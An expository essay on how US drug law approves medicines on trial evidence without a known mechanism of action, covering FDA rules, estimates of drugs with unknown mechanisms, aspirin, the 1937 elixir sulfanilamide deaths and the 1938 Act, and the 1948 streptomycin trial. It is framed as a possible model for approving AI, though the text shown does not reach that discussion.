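# Randomized trials and drug law as substitutes for knowing how drugs work, and as a model for AI approval

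## How a drug can be approved without an explanation of how it works

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine in the United States. Since 1962, the company has had to show through controlled studies in people that the medicine does what it claims, but the law does not require an explanation of how the medicine works. Doctors therefore legally prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, relying on trial results where an explanation is missing. This arrangement appeals to some people who want governments to approve advanced AI models before release, because developers can test those models more easily than they can explain them.

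A drug's mechanism of action is the chain of biological steps by which it produces its effect. For most modern drugs, the chain starts when the drug binds to a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein), and continues through cells and organs to a change the patient notices. Mechanistic evidence is evidence about those steps, such as a laboratory result showing that a compound blocks a certain enzyme. Outcome evidence is evidence about what happens to people who receive the treatment, such as whether they recover or how long they live. A compound may block its target enzyme without helping patients, and patients may improve on a compound whose target nobody has found.

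Outcome evidence needs a comparison, because many sick people get better on their own. Investigators therefore compare people on the new drug with a control group, who receive a placebo, an older treatment or nothing. In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who goes into which group. Waiting for deaths or recoveries can take years, so investigators sometimes measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a heart rhythm or a scan, instead of the outcome that matters to the patient. Relying on a surrogate usually requires a belief about mechanism, although surrogate results are easy to mistake for outcome evidence. For example, doctors who count a steadier heart rhythm as a benefit are assuming that an unsteady rhythm helps cause death.

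### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Premarket approval means that a product may not go on sale until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013) describes the sequence for gathering that evidence for drugs. Scientists first do laboratory and animal research, and a company develops a prototype drug. Before giving it to anyone, the company must file an investigational new drug application and get the FDA's consent. Human trials follow in three phases, each with more people than the last. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose. Phase II looks for signs of benefit in patients who have the disease. Phase III makes larger comparisons and usually includes the pivotal trials, on which the decision about effectiveness mainly rests. The company then compiles its data in a new drug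 application.

According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA reviewers of that application consider whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether the proposed label is appropriate, and whether the manufacturing methods ensure the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. Mechanism is not among the reviewers' three concerns or the reasons applications fail. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, a study of first applications between 2000 and 2012, sorted the deficiencies the FDA had identified into efficacy, safety, manufacturing and labelling, the headings used in the agency's own reviews and letters. A reviewer may well worry more about a strange side effect when nobody knows what the drug does in the body, but that worry counts as a question of safety.

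In the Chemistry World column *Knowing a drug’s exact biochemistry has never been a prerequisite for approval*, Lowe says that convincing evidence of safety and efficacy is enough, though he concedes that much depends on what counts as "enough". His example is metformin, a widely used drug for type 2 diabetes, which went through extensive trials, approval hearings and its whole patented life while its mechanism remained unknown. Knowing the mechanism can still save time, and the review *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that a company that understands its drug's mechanism well may be able to shorten or skip Phase II.

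After approving a drug, the FDA keeps monitoring it for as long as it stays on the market. MedShadow's *Many New Drugs Experience Postmarket Safety Issues* reports a study of 222 products approved between 2001 and 2010, 32% of which later drew a safety communication, a boxed warning or a withdrawal. Those actions ranged from mild to grave, so the figure does not mean that a third of new drugs were dangerous, but it does reflect how little a pivotal trial can rule out. Most of the pivotal trials enrolled fewer than 1,000 patients and followed them for six months or less. If a harm affects one patient in 5,000, a trial with 1,000 people on the drug has only about an 18% chance of including a single case. Nicholas Downing, who worked on the study, told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, that there is "inherent residual uncertainty" about a new drug's safety at the time of approval.

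### What the label must disclose

Each approved drug has a label, a document in 17 numbered sections that is the FDA's main way of informing prescribers. Subsection 12.1 is titled "Mechanism of action". Under section 201.57 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the maker must summarize there what is known about the drug's established mechanism in humans, at levels from the receptor up to the whole body. If the mechanism is unknown, the subsection must contain "a statement about the lack of information", and the application can still go ahead. The current electronic edition, the eCFR, still lists the subsection, and its separate provision for older drugs also calls for a statement when the mode of action is unknown.

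If a drug's mechanism is unknown, the company may not guess at it in the labeling. FDA's guidance *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) warns that speculative claims about untested mechanisms may be false or misleading, as may unsupported hints that a drug's mechanism makes it better than its rivals. Companies must avoid both, and must also leave out the mechanism behind any use that the FDA has not approved.

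The regulation similarly restricts laboratory results. If no adequate clinical study connects a drug's activity in a test tube or an animal to its use in patients, then for most drugs the company needs a waiver to print data on that activity in the clinical pharmacology section. For drugs against infections, it may print test-tube data, but only directly after a set sentence warning that the data's clinical significance is unknown. These limits probably exist because a plausible mechanism helps sell a drug whether or not the drug helps anyone.

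### How many approved drugs lack a settled mechanism

Published estimates run from about 1% to about a third, and most of the spread comes from what each team agreed to call "known".

The highest figure comes from drug labels. For the conference abstract *What do we know about the mechanism of action of drugs*, Araujo, Kwon and Seoane-Vazquez (2013) read the labels of 902 products that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2012 and classed each mechanism as known, unknown or hypothesized. They counted the mechanism as known for 67.6% of the 811 conventional drugs and 85.2% of the 91 biologics (medicines made from living material, such as antibodies). The share was 92.9% for drugs that act throughout the body against infections, but 19.8% for nervous-system drugs and 6.3% for epilepsy drugs. The other third of the conventional drugs includes some whose labels give a hypothesized mechanism.

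A newer count is much lower. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) sorted novel drugs approved between 2013 and 2023 by type of mechanism and classed 49 of the FDA's 583 (8.4%) as "unclear", compared with 12 of 424 (2.8%) at the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Much of the gap comes from drugs that only the FDA approved, which account for 32 of its 49. The paper used broad classes such as "enzyme inhibitor", and a drug can be assigned to one even when much of how inhibiting the enzyme helps patients is unknown.

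The lowest estimate covers only whether a drug's target is known. Earlier reviews had reported that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) looked for targets for the drugs that had none on record. Of 1,382 approved drugs in DrugBank, an online drug database, 127 had no listed primary target. The team set aside those outside the scope of its method, such as diagnostic agents and very large molecules, which left 78. A computer program compared the chemical structure of each with compounds known to bind some 2,500 targets and proposed likely matches, which the team checked against the literature. The team was surprised to find that sensible targets for most of the 78 had already been published but were missing from the databases.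 After the team also accounted for an update to DrugBank, 13 drugs still had no known target, about 1% of the original list.

That result corrects the common impression that medicine is full of drugs about which nothing is known. It does not show that 99% of drugs have an explanation, because identifying a drug's target is only the first step in explaining how it works. Reference works can also evidently list the wrong mechanism for years. The same team found an example in benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug listed as acting on histamine and muscarinic receptors. Their tests found no substantial effect on either, and showed that the drug bound to adrenergic and dopamine receptors instead.

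The label count is the most informative of the three for drug law, because it records what companies were prepared to state under the FDA's rules. By that count, roughly one new drug in three reached the market with no mechanism described as established on its label.

### Aspirin

Aspirin is the best-known drug whose mechanism was explained long after it came into use. Felix Hoffmann made it at the German company Bayer in 1897, according to an abstract in DrugBank, and Bayer sold it from 1899. People took it for pain, fever and inflammation for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained the central step of its mechanism in *Inhibition of prostaglandin synthesis as a mechanism of action for aspirin-like drugs* (1971). Aspirin inhibits an enzyme, now called cyclooxygenase, that the body needs to make prostaglandins, which cause inflammation, swelling, pain and fever.

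His explanation also showed why pain relief came with stomach damage, which patients had noticed but decades of use had not explained. Some prostaglandins protect the stomach, and a drug that stops the body from making them removes that protection along with the pain.

The theory was still disputed in 1978. *The mode of action of aspirin-like drugs* (Vane, 1978) called it "monumentally secure" but was still answering a critic, M. J. H. Smith, who defended an alternative view. Drug labels remained less definite than Vane. Araujo and colleagues found no label that gave the mechanism as known among the anti-inflammatory and antirheumatic products in their sample, a class that includes many drugs related to aspirin.

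Aspirin went on sale decades before the United States required approval for any drug, so its sale doesn't show that regulators will approve a drug without knowing how it works. Metformin is better evidence about the law because it went through trials and hearings.

### Three claims about mechanism

People who cite this history tend to treat three different claims as one. The first is that researchers can show that a drug works without knowing its mechanism. The second is that people can find a drug and use it well without knowing its mechanism. The third is that a regulator should not require a known mechanism before allowing a drug to be sold.

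A randomized trial can show that a drug works without showing how. If chance alone decided who received the drug, and those who received it lived longer by a margin too large to be luck, the drug very probably lengthened their lives. It is harder to tell how far the result applies to older patients, larger doses or longer use than the trial included, and doctors often rely on some idea of how the drug works to judge this.

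Chemists can find drugs without starting from a mechanism. In phenotypic screening, they test compounds for a visible effect on cells, tissues or animals and leave the target for later. *How were new medicines discovered?* traced the 50 small-molecule drugs approved between 1999 and 2008 that were the first to work by a new mechanism. Phenotypic screening produced 28 of them and target-based methods 17, even though the industry put most of its effort into targets in that period. Sadri, in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, credits target-based tests with only 9.4% of all approved small-molecule drugs, though that count reaches back 150 years and includes many drugs from before such tests existed. But investors and colleagues still expect a proposed mechanism. *measuring drug target success*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that anyone who advances a drug without one will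 "lose all credibility".

Although a drug can be approved without a known mechanism, the FDA guidance lists mechanism among the things a prescriber should weigh, and the Code of Federal Regulations calls for it in several parts of the label. If a company knows how its drug interferes with another, it must briefly describe the mechanism. If a well-understood mechanism could harm a developing fetus, the company must explain it in the section on pregnancy. Human data on drug use in pregnancy are often limited. Araujo and colleagues argued that missing mechanisms could lead to safety and efficacy problems, but their data did little to support this. They found no significant difference in known mechanisms when they looked at products withdrawn for safety reasons, though withdrawals are rare and the test was weak.

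The claim about law does not follow from either of the other two. A legislature could accept that trials prove benefit and still require a known mechanism, because trials of 1,000 people miss rare harms. It could also value mechanisms but not require them, because such a rule would have kept metformin from people with diabetes. United States law does not require a known mechanism, but the label must say when the mechanism is unknown.

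The 1948 streptomycin trial is evidence for the claim about proof, but it was British and changed no American statute. The deaths of 1937 and the laws of 1938 and 1962 concern the claim about what a regulator may demand. The trial of heart-rhythm drugs that overturned a trusted mechanism supports a stronger claim than the one about proof, namely that a good explanation can mislead doctors when nobody has checked what happens to patients. In some recent approvals, however, the FDA accepted evidence about mechanism in place of part of the outcome evidence it would normally want.

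## The 1937 elixir sulfanilamide deaths and the 1938 drug law

Before 1938, a company in the United States could sell a new medicine without testing it or telling the government. Congress changed this after a liquid medicine, elixir sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in the autumn of 1937. The 1938 law required companies to provide evidence only that a new drug was safe. It did not mention control groups, effectiveness or mechanism, so it was not the start of modern drug trials.

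### What officials could do under the 1906 Act

The *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906* prohibited interstate trade in "adulterated" or "misbranded" drugs, but a drug could meet all its rules and still be deadly. A drug was adulterated if it fell short of the strength or purity its maker claimed. It was also adulterated if it was sold under a name listed in one of the two official reference books of standard preparations and didn't meet the standard given there, unless the package said so. A drug was misbranded if its label made a false or misleading statement about the drug or its ingredients, or failed to disclose certain substances such as alcohol, morphine and cocaine.

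The 1906 Act was stricter about sweets than about drugs. It treated confectionery as adulterated if it contained any ingredient harmful to health, and it had a similar rule for poisons added to food. In 1937 it therefore prohibited a toxic solvent in a raspberry sweet but allowed the same solvent in an honestly labeled raspberry medicine. The lawyer David Cavers advised the Department of Agriculture, which then housed the FDA, on the first bill to replace the Act. He explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the drafters could not simply copy the food rule, because many useful drugs contain ingredients that are poisonous in large amounts or in the wrong patient.

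Claims about what a drug could cure were even harder to police. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on misleading labels did not cover them. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which made a drug misbranded if its label carried a claim of curative effect that was "false and fraudulent". Because of the word "fraudulent", prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive as well as that the claim was wrong. The producer of Banbar, an extract of the horsetail weed sold to people with diabetes, was acquitted under this amendment. Cavers points out that the weed was harmless in itself, but a diabetic who took Banbar instead of insulin would die as surely as if it were a poison.

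### The elixir

Sulfanilamide was among the first drugs that worked against bacterial infections. Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* traces it to the German bacteriologist Gerhard Domagk, who found that a compound called prontosil protected mice from certain bacteria. Later research showed that sulfanilamide was the active part of prontosil and could fight streptococcal infections in people. Nobody held a patent on it, and several American companies began to sell it, mostly in solid form.

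Some doctors thought the use of sulfanilamide was spreading too fast. According to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP), major medical journals printed warnings about its possible dangers, and in the summer of 1937 the FDA surveyed manufacturers and drafted an outline for regulating it. They were worried about sulfanilamide itself, which did not cause the deaths that autumn.

In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted sulfanilamide as a liquid. The drug does not dissolve easily, but according to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Cole Watkins, found by experiment that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial liquid. The company's control laboratory checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance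 and found them satisfactory, but nobody checked whether it was toxic. The company made 240 gallons and sent out 633 shipments, starting in early September.

Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide* lists the product's composition as 72% diethylene glycol (the solvent), 16% water and 10% sulfanilamide, with small amounts of raspberry extract, saccharin and coloring. The label did not mention diethylene glycol, so a doctor who knew its dangers could not tell from the bottle that the product contained it.

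On October 11, physicians in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association (AMA) that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide compound had caused several deaths. The AMA asked for samples and wired the company for the formula. Its laboratory identified diethylene glycol as the poison, and the AMA warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths only on October 14, when a New York physician contacted its headquarters. An inspector from its Kansas City station then confirmed that eight children and one adult had died.

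Many of the victims were children with sore throats. The victims were ill for one to three weeks, in severe pain, as their kidneys failed, and doctors had no antidote. A. S. Calhoun, a physician for more than 25 years, lost six patients, including his best friend. He wrote that he had used the medicine for years before it became "a deadly poison in its newest and most modern form". His experience with the older form was evidence about sulfanilamide but not about the new solvent.

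### The search and the legal ground for it

By the time FDA inspectors reached Bristol, the company had sent telegrams asking more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, without telling them it was lethal. At the FDA's insistence, it sent a second, stronger message. The agency then assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to search for the product, and state and local health officials joined them.

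FDA inspectors traced the elixir through shipping records, order slips and interviews with the firm's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities jailed him. Some druggists had sold the elixir to people whose names they did not know. Some doctors had kept no addresses for their patients, and others would not admit what they had prescribed. A South Carolina doctor told an inspector that none of the five patients he had given it to had died, when in fact four had. The inspector asked around the town, heard about a dead mill worker, and found a bottle of the elixir that the man's family had placed on his grave.

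The FDA made 25 seizures, all on a charge of misbranding. It argued that the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this product contained no alcohol. According to Ballentine, the agency would have had no legal charge if the company had called the product a "solution". Walter Campbell, who headed the FDA, described the charge as "technical and trivial". The 1906 Act also limited seizure mostly to goods in transit, unsold or still in their original unbroken packages. Inspectors evidently had to rely on persuasion to recover opened bottles from people's homes.

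They recovered 234 gallons and one pint. Ballentine attributes all the deaths to the remainder, which was just under six gallons.

Sources disagree slightly about how many people died. The medical toxicologist Paul Wax gives 105 in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), and Akst breaks the same total down into 71 adults and 34 children. USP, which publishes the United States Pharmacopeia, gives 107. Figures from the time are lower. On October 22, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Fatal Elixir* (1937) reported 14 deaths, and Cavers, writing soon after the law passed, counted at least 73 and perhaps over 90. Some uncertainty is unsurprising given the poor records the inspectors found.

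### What would have prevented the deaths

Ballentine and Cavers both conclude that a few animal tests would have exposed the danger, and that Watkins could also have found it by reading. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* notes that other laboratories had published reports that diethylene glycol had poisoned laboratory animals, and that the FDA had advised against using glycols in food. Watkins apparently knew of neither. A rule requiring companies to submit safety evidence before selling a drug would have caught both failures, because an official would have seen the name of the solvent and noticed that the company had not tested it.

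An animal test would not have needed randomization, because kidney failure in healthy animals soon after a dose is easy to recognize. But if Watkins had tried the elixir only on himself and a colleague, both might well have stayed healthy, which could have misled the company. AIHP reports that more than 300 people were hospitalized, so most of those poisoned probably survived. A Georgia druggist told an inspector that only one customer had taken the elixir, and that this customer had drunk six ounces without ill effects. The customer was unharmed, but the inspector later learned that two other people had bought the elixir from the same store and that both had died.

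Other remedies would have done less. The AMA told physicians that the deaths should be a final warning against prescribing "semi-secret unstandardised preparations", but doctors could hardly follow that advice consistently while companies were free to leave solvents off their labels. Fear of a ruined reputation had not been enough to make the company test its product. Its owner, Samuel Evans Massengill, denied responsibility and insisted that there had been no error in manufacture. He was right about the manufacturing. The factory had made exactly the mixture designed by Watkins, who killed himself after learning of the deaths.

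Chemists and doctors could show that the solvent, diethylene glycol, destroyed the kidneys without knowing how. The AMA's chemists found the poison by analyzing the product, and doctors already knew that people had taken sulfanilamide safely as tablets and powder. The mechanism took decades to work out. *Neurological Manifestation of Recreational Fatal and Near-Fatal Diethylene Glycol Poisonings*, a case series with a review of earlier research, explains that the body turns diethylene glycol into two main products, 2-hydroxyethoxyacetic acid and diglycolic acid. Researchers attributed much of the harm to 2-hydroxyethoxyacetic acid until Landry and colleagues proposed that diglycolic acid causes it by entering cells, particularly in the kidneys.

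The company tried to use this ignorance in its defense. In a dispute with Time magazine, it cited an unnamed group of scientists as saying that probably "no chemist or pharmacologist will ever be able to determine exactly what happened". That argument would have protected the elixir if officials had needed to establish a mechanism before acting, but they could justify removing it from sale with evidence of what happened to the people who took it.

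Deaths from diethylene glycol have continued in countries that regulate medicines. In 2022 children in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan died after taking syrups contaminated with it or the related ethylene glycol, and in 2025 children in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh died after taking a contaminated cough syrup. India and Indonesia both license drug manufacturers, and chemists have long known how to test for the poison. Watkins chose his solvent deliberately, but in modern cases it usually contaminates or replaces a harmless ingredient. Approving a safe formula does not prevent this unless someone also tests the ingredients the factory buys and stops production when the factory skips the test.

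### From the deaths to a new-drug section

Congress was already considering a new food and drug law when the elixir went on sale. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, had introduced the first bill in June 1933. Food, drug and cosmetic companies opposed it, most newspapers ignored it, and Congress spent years arguing over advertising and the seizure of goods.

None of the earlier bills required premarket approval. Cavers recalls that the drafters of the 1933 bill were told to revise the law within its existing framework, in which the FDA policed violations after they happened. He thought a licensing system would have protected consumers much better if it had been feasible, but that Congress would not have accepted one. The 1933 bill treated a drug as adulterated if it was dangerous when used as its label directed, which would have given inspectors a proper reason to seize the elixir,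 but only once it was on sale. Cavers concluded that the disaster could quite possibly have happened under any of these bills.

The deaths changed what Congress would accept. *Elixir Sulfanilamide—Massengill* (1938), a published version of the Secretary of Agriculture's report on the case, records that the report responded to resolutions passed by the Senate and the House in mid-November 1937. The Secretary, Henry Wallace, also distributed photographs of a six-year-old girl killed by the elixir. According to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, officials used the deaths to argue that new drugs needed a "governmental licensing system". In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Carpenter named the tragedy as the main cause of premarket approval.

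Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs that autumn, and the Senate passed it without debate in May 1938. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky had written a fuller version, which Congress added to the main bill with minor changes. In the last serious fight over the main bill, apple growers wanted the courts to have more power to overturn federal limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. President Roosevelt signed the law on June 25, 1938.

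The elixir deaths produced the 1938 Act's section on new drugs, though people often credit them with the whole Act. Cavers, who had followed the bill from the start, saw little reason at any point to doubt that Congress would pass some new law. According to Wax, the section on new drugs moved the FDA from confiscating adulterated drugs toward overseeing the evaluation of new ones.

### What a company had to submit

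Section 505 of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) banned shipping a "new drug" between states unless an application for it was in effect. A drug was new if qualified experts did not generally recognize it as safe for the uses on its label. Even a drug that investigations had led experts to recognize as safe remained new until people had used it widely or for some time outside those investigations. The definition depended partly on a drug's composition, so a familiar drug in an unfamiliar solvent could count as new. Congress exempted many older medicines, namely those that had been subject to the 1906 Act and whose labels still made the same statements about how to use them.

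The application had to contain:

- full reports of investigations into whether the drug was safe
- a full list of its components
- a full statement of its composition
- a description of how and where the company made and packed it
- samples, if the Secretary of Agriculture asked for them
- the proposed labeling

Massengill would therefore have had to name diethylene glycol to the government, but not necessarily to patients. Another section of the Act required labels to list a drug's active ingredients and certain other substances, but diethylene glycol was not among them.

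After offering the company a hearing, the Secretary had to refuse an application on any of four grounds. The first was that the company had not done "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug was safe when used as labeled. The others were that the tests showed the drug was unsafe or failed to show that it was safe, that the manufacturing controls were inadequate, and that the Secretary lacked enough information to decide. On paper, the company had to prove that its drug was safe.

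Congress did not define "adequate tests". The section does not mention animals, human volunteers, control groups or random assignment. The phrase "reasonably applicable" tied the standard to the methods scientists had at the time, so officials could expect better tests as methods improved. A related clause let the Secretary suspend an application already in effect if tests by newer methods, or doctors' experience with the drug, showed the drug was unsafe.

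In section 505 of the Act, "substantial evidence" was a standard for court review. If a company appealed the refusal of its application, the court had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact as long as substantial evidence supported them. This placed no demand on the company's research, unlike the 1962 standard for effectiveness, which used the same words.

Other sections covered drugs already on sale. A drug was now misbranded if it was dangerous when used as its label directed, which closed the gap that had forced the FDA to argue about the word "elixir". A drug was also misbranded if its labeling was "false or misleading in any particular", so prosecutors no longer had to prove that a false claim of a cure was intended to defraud. They still had to bring a case against each product and persuade a court.

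### Approval by silence

A new-drug application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after the company filed it, unless the Secretary acted first. He could postpone that date in writing to as late as 180 days after filing. If he did not refuse the application before it took effect, the company could sell the drug without any official having to sign anything or state that it was safe.

Copeland's separate bill would have kept a drug off the market until the Secretary issued a notice recording his finding that it was "not unsafe for use". The Act as passed instead let the drug through if officials did nothing.

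The deadline therefore weakened the burden of proof that Congress had placed on companies. An application with poor tests was supposed to fail, but it failed only if someone at the FDA read it, found the fault, gave notice, offered a hearing and issued an order before the deadline. The workload was heavy. *Part III* of the FDA's online history counts more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years, or about 13 a week, and 13,000 by 1962.

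The rule had a reasonable purpose, because without a deadline an agency can block a useful drug simply by not reviewing it. Officials have little reason to hurry, since the public is more likely to blame them for a death from a bad drug than for one that a delayed drug would have prevented. A time limit makes them decide which applications need attention. But the rule treated an application nobody had examined the same as one a reviewer had found sound, and a doctor could not tell the two apart. The Act also prohibited companies from mentioning in labeling or advertising that an application was in effect. In 1962, Congress replaced the rule with a requirement for explicit approval.

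Even this weak form of approval would probably have stopped a drug like the elixir. Massengill would have had to report its safety investigations, and it had done none. The section may have mainly made companies do tests they could previously skip, whether or not an official studied the results closely. It offered less protection against rare or slow harms, which even competent tests can miss.

### How effectiveness came into judgments of safety

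Under the 1938 Act, the Secretary could not refuse a drug merely because it did not work. Every ground for refusal concerned safety, manufacturing or missing information about safety. Congress confirmed the omission in 1962 when it inserted the words "and whether such drug is effective in use" after the section's requirement for reports on safety.

In practice, FDA officials considered a drug's benefits when they judged whether a risky drug was safe, as the historian Harry Marks describes in *The Progress of Experiment* and Carpenter describes in *Reputation and Power*. Few powerful drugs are harmless. A drug that damages the blood of some patients may be acceptable for a disease that would otherwise kill them, but not for a headache. An official deciding whether such a drug is "safe" therefore needs to know what it is for and how well it works.

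The wording of the Act gave them some support. A drug had to be safe "under the conditions prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in its labeling, and those conditions included the disease. Cavers's point about Banbar extends this reasoning to drugs that are harmless in themselves, since a worthless remedy for a fatal disease can kill by keeping the patient from an effective one. But he was writing about the seizure of drugs already on sale, and the Act did not clearly allow officials to use the same argument against a new-drug application.

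This informal practice gave officials a reason to ask for evidence of benefit when a drug was toxic or the disease was serious, but they had no legal standard for how good that evidence should be. A company could support its claims with the opinions of doctors who had tried the drug on their own patients without a comparison group. If a new drug was harmless and treated a minor complaint, its effectiveness had little bearing on its safety, so the company could sell it once the waiting period had passed. If the drug did not work, the government's main remedy was to prove in court that the label was false or misleading.

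## The 1948 streptomycin trial

Many patients with tuberculosis of the lungs recovered without drugs, so doctors needed a control group to tell whether a new drug worked. In 1947 and 1948 the Medical Research Council (MRC), Britain's public funder of medical research, used random numbers to decide which patients would receive streptomycin, a new antibiotic. Far fewer patients died in the first six months in the streptomycin group than in the control group. The trial became a model for later drug research, including the controlled studies that United States law has required since 1962.

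### A scarce drug and an unpredictable disease

Albert Schatz, a doctoral student at Rutgers University, isolated streptomycin in 1943. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) describes the demand that followed in Britain, where tuberculosis killed about 25,000 people a year. Patients and their doctors flooded the government with requests, the BBC broadcast emergency appeals for the drug, and a black market appeared. British firms could make streptomycin only on a pilot scale, and American export quotas limited imports. The government bought 50 kg for the MRC for $320,000.

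The MRC gave some of its streptomycin to patients with miliary tuberculosis, which spreads through the body, and tuberculous meningitis, which attacks the membranes around the brain. Both had almost always been fatal, so any recovery was convincing evidence for the drug, even without a control group. Crofton (2004), the doctor who coordinated the trial at the Brompton Hospital in London, explains in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* that patients with tuberculosis of the lungs often recovered even when the disease was very advanced. The MRC therefore needed a control group to test the drug on them.

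Doctors had already misjudged one tuberculosis drug, a gold compound called sanocrysin, which they used widely for about a decade from 1925. In 1931 a team in Detroit matched 24 patients to form two similar groups, then flipped a coin to decide which group would get sanocrysin and which would get injections of distilled water. The patients given water did better than those given sanocrysin.

Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician on the MRC's committee, argued that it would be unethical not to compare streptomycin with bed rest, the standard treatment. There was too little streptomycin to treat everyone, which made a control group easier to defend. Control patients also got a hospital bed sooner than usual, and the MRC intended to give them the drug later if it proved valuable.

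The shortage explains why some patients went without streptomycin, but not why the MRC used random numbers to choose who received it. Yoshioka did not find the word "random" in the MRC's 1946 files on streptomycin, and only one letter from that year mentions the scheme. He tentatively concludes that Hill wanted comparable groups, and that the MRC could use Hill's method because it also protected the trial from pressure and suspicions of favoritism. When one senior physician caught tuberculosis, the MRC found him a supply outside the trial rather than make an exception to its admission rules.

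### Sealed envelopes

Patients had to be between 15 and 30 years old, with acute, worsening tuberculosis in both lungs that had probably begun recently. Laboratory tests had to confirm the diagnosis, and the disease had to be unsuitable for collapse therapy, in which doctors collapsed part of a lung to rest it. These limits gave the MRC fairly similar patients for whom bed rest was the only standard treatment left.

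A panel first decided whether to accept each patient a consultant proposed. If it accepted the patient, staff at the central office opened the next envelope in a numbered series, which contained a card marked S for streptomycin or C for control. Hill had used random numbers to draw up a separate series for each sex at each hospital. The outside of each envelope showed only the hospital's name and a number, and neither the investigators nor the coordinator knew the order of the cards.

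Most earlier researchers had used alternation, giving the treatment to every second patient. Its weakness is that a doctor who knows which treatment comes next can use that to decide whom to enroll. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* adds that this knowledge may also affect what the doctor tells the patient about the trial.

In 1933 the MRC asked Hill to review a trial of a pneumonia serum in which alternation had failed. According to *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials* (Matthews, 2026), doctors had deliberately placed older patients in the control group to avoid wasting serum on them. Older patients are more likely to die of pneumonia, so this would have made the serum look better than it was. Hill's report was so damning that the MRC's secretary would not release it even to the doctors who had run the trial. Hill still recommended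 alternation in his 1937 textbook, describing it as a form of random allocation, and dropped the advice only in the sixth edition, in 1955.

Historians disagree about how much the streptomycin trial owed to statistical theory. The statistician Ronald Fisher had argued in the 1930s that random assignment lets researchers calculate the effect of a treatment and the uncertainty around it, and some historians trace the trial to his work. Chalmers (2010), in *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation based on random numbers*, rejects this account and argues that Hill simply wanted to stop doctors from foreseeing the next assignment. Matthews accepts that this was Hill's motive but thinks Hill underrated what Fisher had shown. Matthews's view of what randomization achieves is more convincing, because concealment alone would not protect a trial from patterns in the order in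 which patients arrive.

Both groups rested in bed. Three specialists graded their monthly chest X-rays, and bacteriologists examined their sputum, without knowing who had received the drug. D'Arcy Hart, who helped design the trial, admits in *A change in scientific approach* (1999) that it was not double blind, meaning that patients and doctors were not both kept unaware of who was on the drug. Control patients received no placebo injections and usually stayed in different wards. He considered the trial inferior in these respects to the MRC's 1943–44 trial of patulin, a mold extract, in more than a thousand workers with colds. Knowing who was on streptomycin could have changed how staff cared for patients, though this probably could not account for a large difference in deaths.

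Crofton says that neither group of patients knew it was in a trial, which modern consent rules would not allow. He also says that the MRC kept the trial confidential for all of its 15 months.

### Whether it was the first randomized trial

The MRC began a randomized trial of whooping cough vaccines in 1946, before the first tuberculosis patients entered the streptomycin trial in 1947. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) nevertheless calls the streptomycin trial "the first ever randomized controlled trial", as many writers do. The streptomycin trial finished sooner, and its results appeared three years before those of the vaccine trial.

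Earlier trials had also assigned treatments by chance. In 1944, William Feldman and Corwin Hinshaw of the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota were tossing coins to choose between matched tuberculosis patients. Matthews describes an 1835 trial in which skeptical physicians in Nuremberg shuffled numbered vials of a homeopathic solution and a neutral one before handing them out. D'Arcy Hart claims only that the streptomycin trial is widely accepted as the first randomized trial of a cure.

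A better reason for the trial's fame is that *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Medical Research Council, 1948) described in detail how the MRC had kept the assignments secret, so readers could judge whether the comparison was fair. Even so, many researchers did not adopt the method at once. Matthews notes that alternation remained common long afterward, and the MRC itself used it in some later streptomycin trials.

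### What happened to the patients

| | Streptomycin and bed rest | Bed rest alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 55 | 52 |
| Deaths within 6 months | 4 (7%) | 14 (27%) |
| Considerable improvement on X-ray at 6 months | 51% | 8% |
| Bacilli still growing from sputum at 6 months | 47 patients | 50 patients |
| Deaths within 12 months | 12 (22%) | 24 (46%) |

The six-month death rates differed by about 20 percentage points, so doctors had to treat about five patients with streptomycin to avert one death in that period. Crofton gives 15 control deaths at six months instead of 14, but 14 is probably right because it matches the calculations in Armitage (2009), *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*, which puts the control group's death rate at 3.70 times the treated group's.

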